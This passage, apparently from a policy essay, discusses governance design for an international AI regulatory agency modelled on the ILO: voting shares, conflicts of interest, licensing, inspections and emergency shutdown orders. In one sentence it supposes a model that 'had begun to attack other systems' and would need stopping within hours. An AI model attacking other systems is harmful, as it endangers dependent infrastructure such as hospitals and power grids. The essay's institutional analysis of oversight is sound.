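A developer that takes orders from its government would resemble the Soviet managers who filled employers' seats at the ILO. If one state directed the holders of four of the 14 industry seats, it would control five of the council's 56 votes, including its own, while every other government would have at most one. The ten independent industry members would then need nine allies to block a proposal, instead of the five needed when all 14 vote together.

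Excluding state-owned companies would not solve this, because a government can also give orders to a private company through contracts, export controls or security laws. The agency could judge a company's independence by the same signs the ILO uses, such as who can dismiss its head. A limit on seats per home country would be cruder but easier to apply, and it would work even if nobody could prove that a government was giving orders.

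Conflict-of-interest rules usually require a member with a stake in a decision to stand aside. Such a rule would exclude every developer from a vote on a general standard for frontier models, even though developers have seats because they have a stake in the outcome. If the vote were on a licence for one company's model, only the applicant would have to stand aside. If the applicant had three seats, 53 members would remain, and 18 of them could defeat a licence that needed two-thirds of the vote. The applicant's rivals would have 11 of the 18 votes needed to defeat it.

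A company's rival may also be its supplier. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which owns DeepMind. If Google's members voted on Anthropic's licence, a refusal would remove a competitor but might lose Google a very large customer. Nobody could tell which interest decided the vote, and neither interest concerns the model's safety.

Delay is a problem whether or not developers have votes. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They expect slow talks when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when private industry knows much more than governments, and both are true of AI. They also warn that a single central body can make lobbying cheaper, because companies have only one institution to influence.

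The ILO took three years and three months to produce its platform Convention. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer that kept up that pace for that long would end with about 90 times as much computing power as it started with. A numerical limit in a standard would therefore be out of date before the final vote. The assembly could instead settle the principles and let the council revise the numbers every few months. But the numbers would then matter more than the principles, and developers would have more influence through their seats on the council than through those in the assembly.

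### Which decisions developers could vote on

An agency can give developers different rights in different functions. The table shows one possible division, which draws on the ILO for standards and on Ayres and Braithwaite for enforcement.

| Decision | Governments | Developers | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Vote | Vote or advise | Vote or advise |
| Inspections | Set the budget and the rules | Advise on test methods | Accompany inspectors and read their reports |
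| Licences | Vote, or leave it to the staff | Give evidence | Challenge a licence before a tribunal |
| Emergency orders | Review them afterwards | Help to carry them out | Ask for an order |

The case for giving developers a vote is strongest on standards, because a standard applies to all developers, states can still decline to ratify it, and developers could use their vote to hold out until other voters correct a technical mistake. But developers could also oppose a sound standard because it would cost them money. Under 2:1:1 shares, they would need only about one in six government votes to defeat it.

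Giving developers only an advisory seat removes that danger. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, for example, proposes that countries alone decide the agenda for talks on advanced AI. But removing the developers' vote also changes the power of the other groups. In a 2:1:1 agency, governments would hold exactly two-thirds of the remaining votes, enough to adopt standards without the public's delegates. If the public had a larger share, or the rule required more than two-thirds, governments and the public would each have a veto. With only these two blocs voting, the public's vote either never affects the result or can block any standard.

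A developer with a vote on inspections would learn of a visit before the inspectors arrived and could help delay it, much as employers held up the ILO's supervision in 2012. Developers' advice is valuable earlier, when the staff are working out how to test a model and have not yet chosen whose model to test. Public interest groups could have the rights that most Australian states were giving to elected union safety representatives when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote. In their model, these representatives accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, receive the report and can take the case further if the inspector does not.

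Votes on licences would encourage rivals to exclude one another, but could also lead them to protect one another, depending on what the vote is for. If granting a licence needed two-thirds of the council, developers could join with a few governments to keep out a newcomer. If withdrawing one needed two-thirds, the 14 industry members and five others could let any company that broke the rules keep its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies cooperate with a regulator that can raise its penalties step by step, up to closing the business, and take little notice of penalties it could never impose in practice. Withdrawing a licence would be one of those ineffective penalties if other developers could block it.

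An emergency order might have to stop a model within hours, for example after someone had stolen a copy or the model had begun to attack other systems. Fifty-six members could not meet, consult their groups and vote in that time. The director would have to act alone, and the council could confirm or cancel the order days later. The developer's engineers would have to take part from the start, since they know how to shut the model down and which hospitals or power grids depend on it. Their company should have no vote on the order but should be able to appeal to an independent court. Ayres and Braithwaite consider this right essential wherever a regulator has such strong powers.
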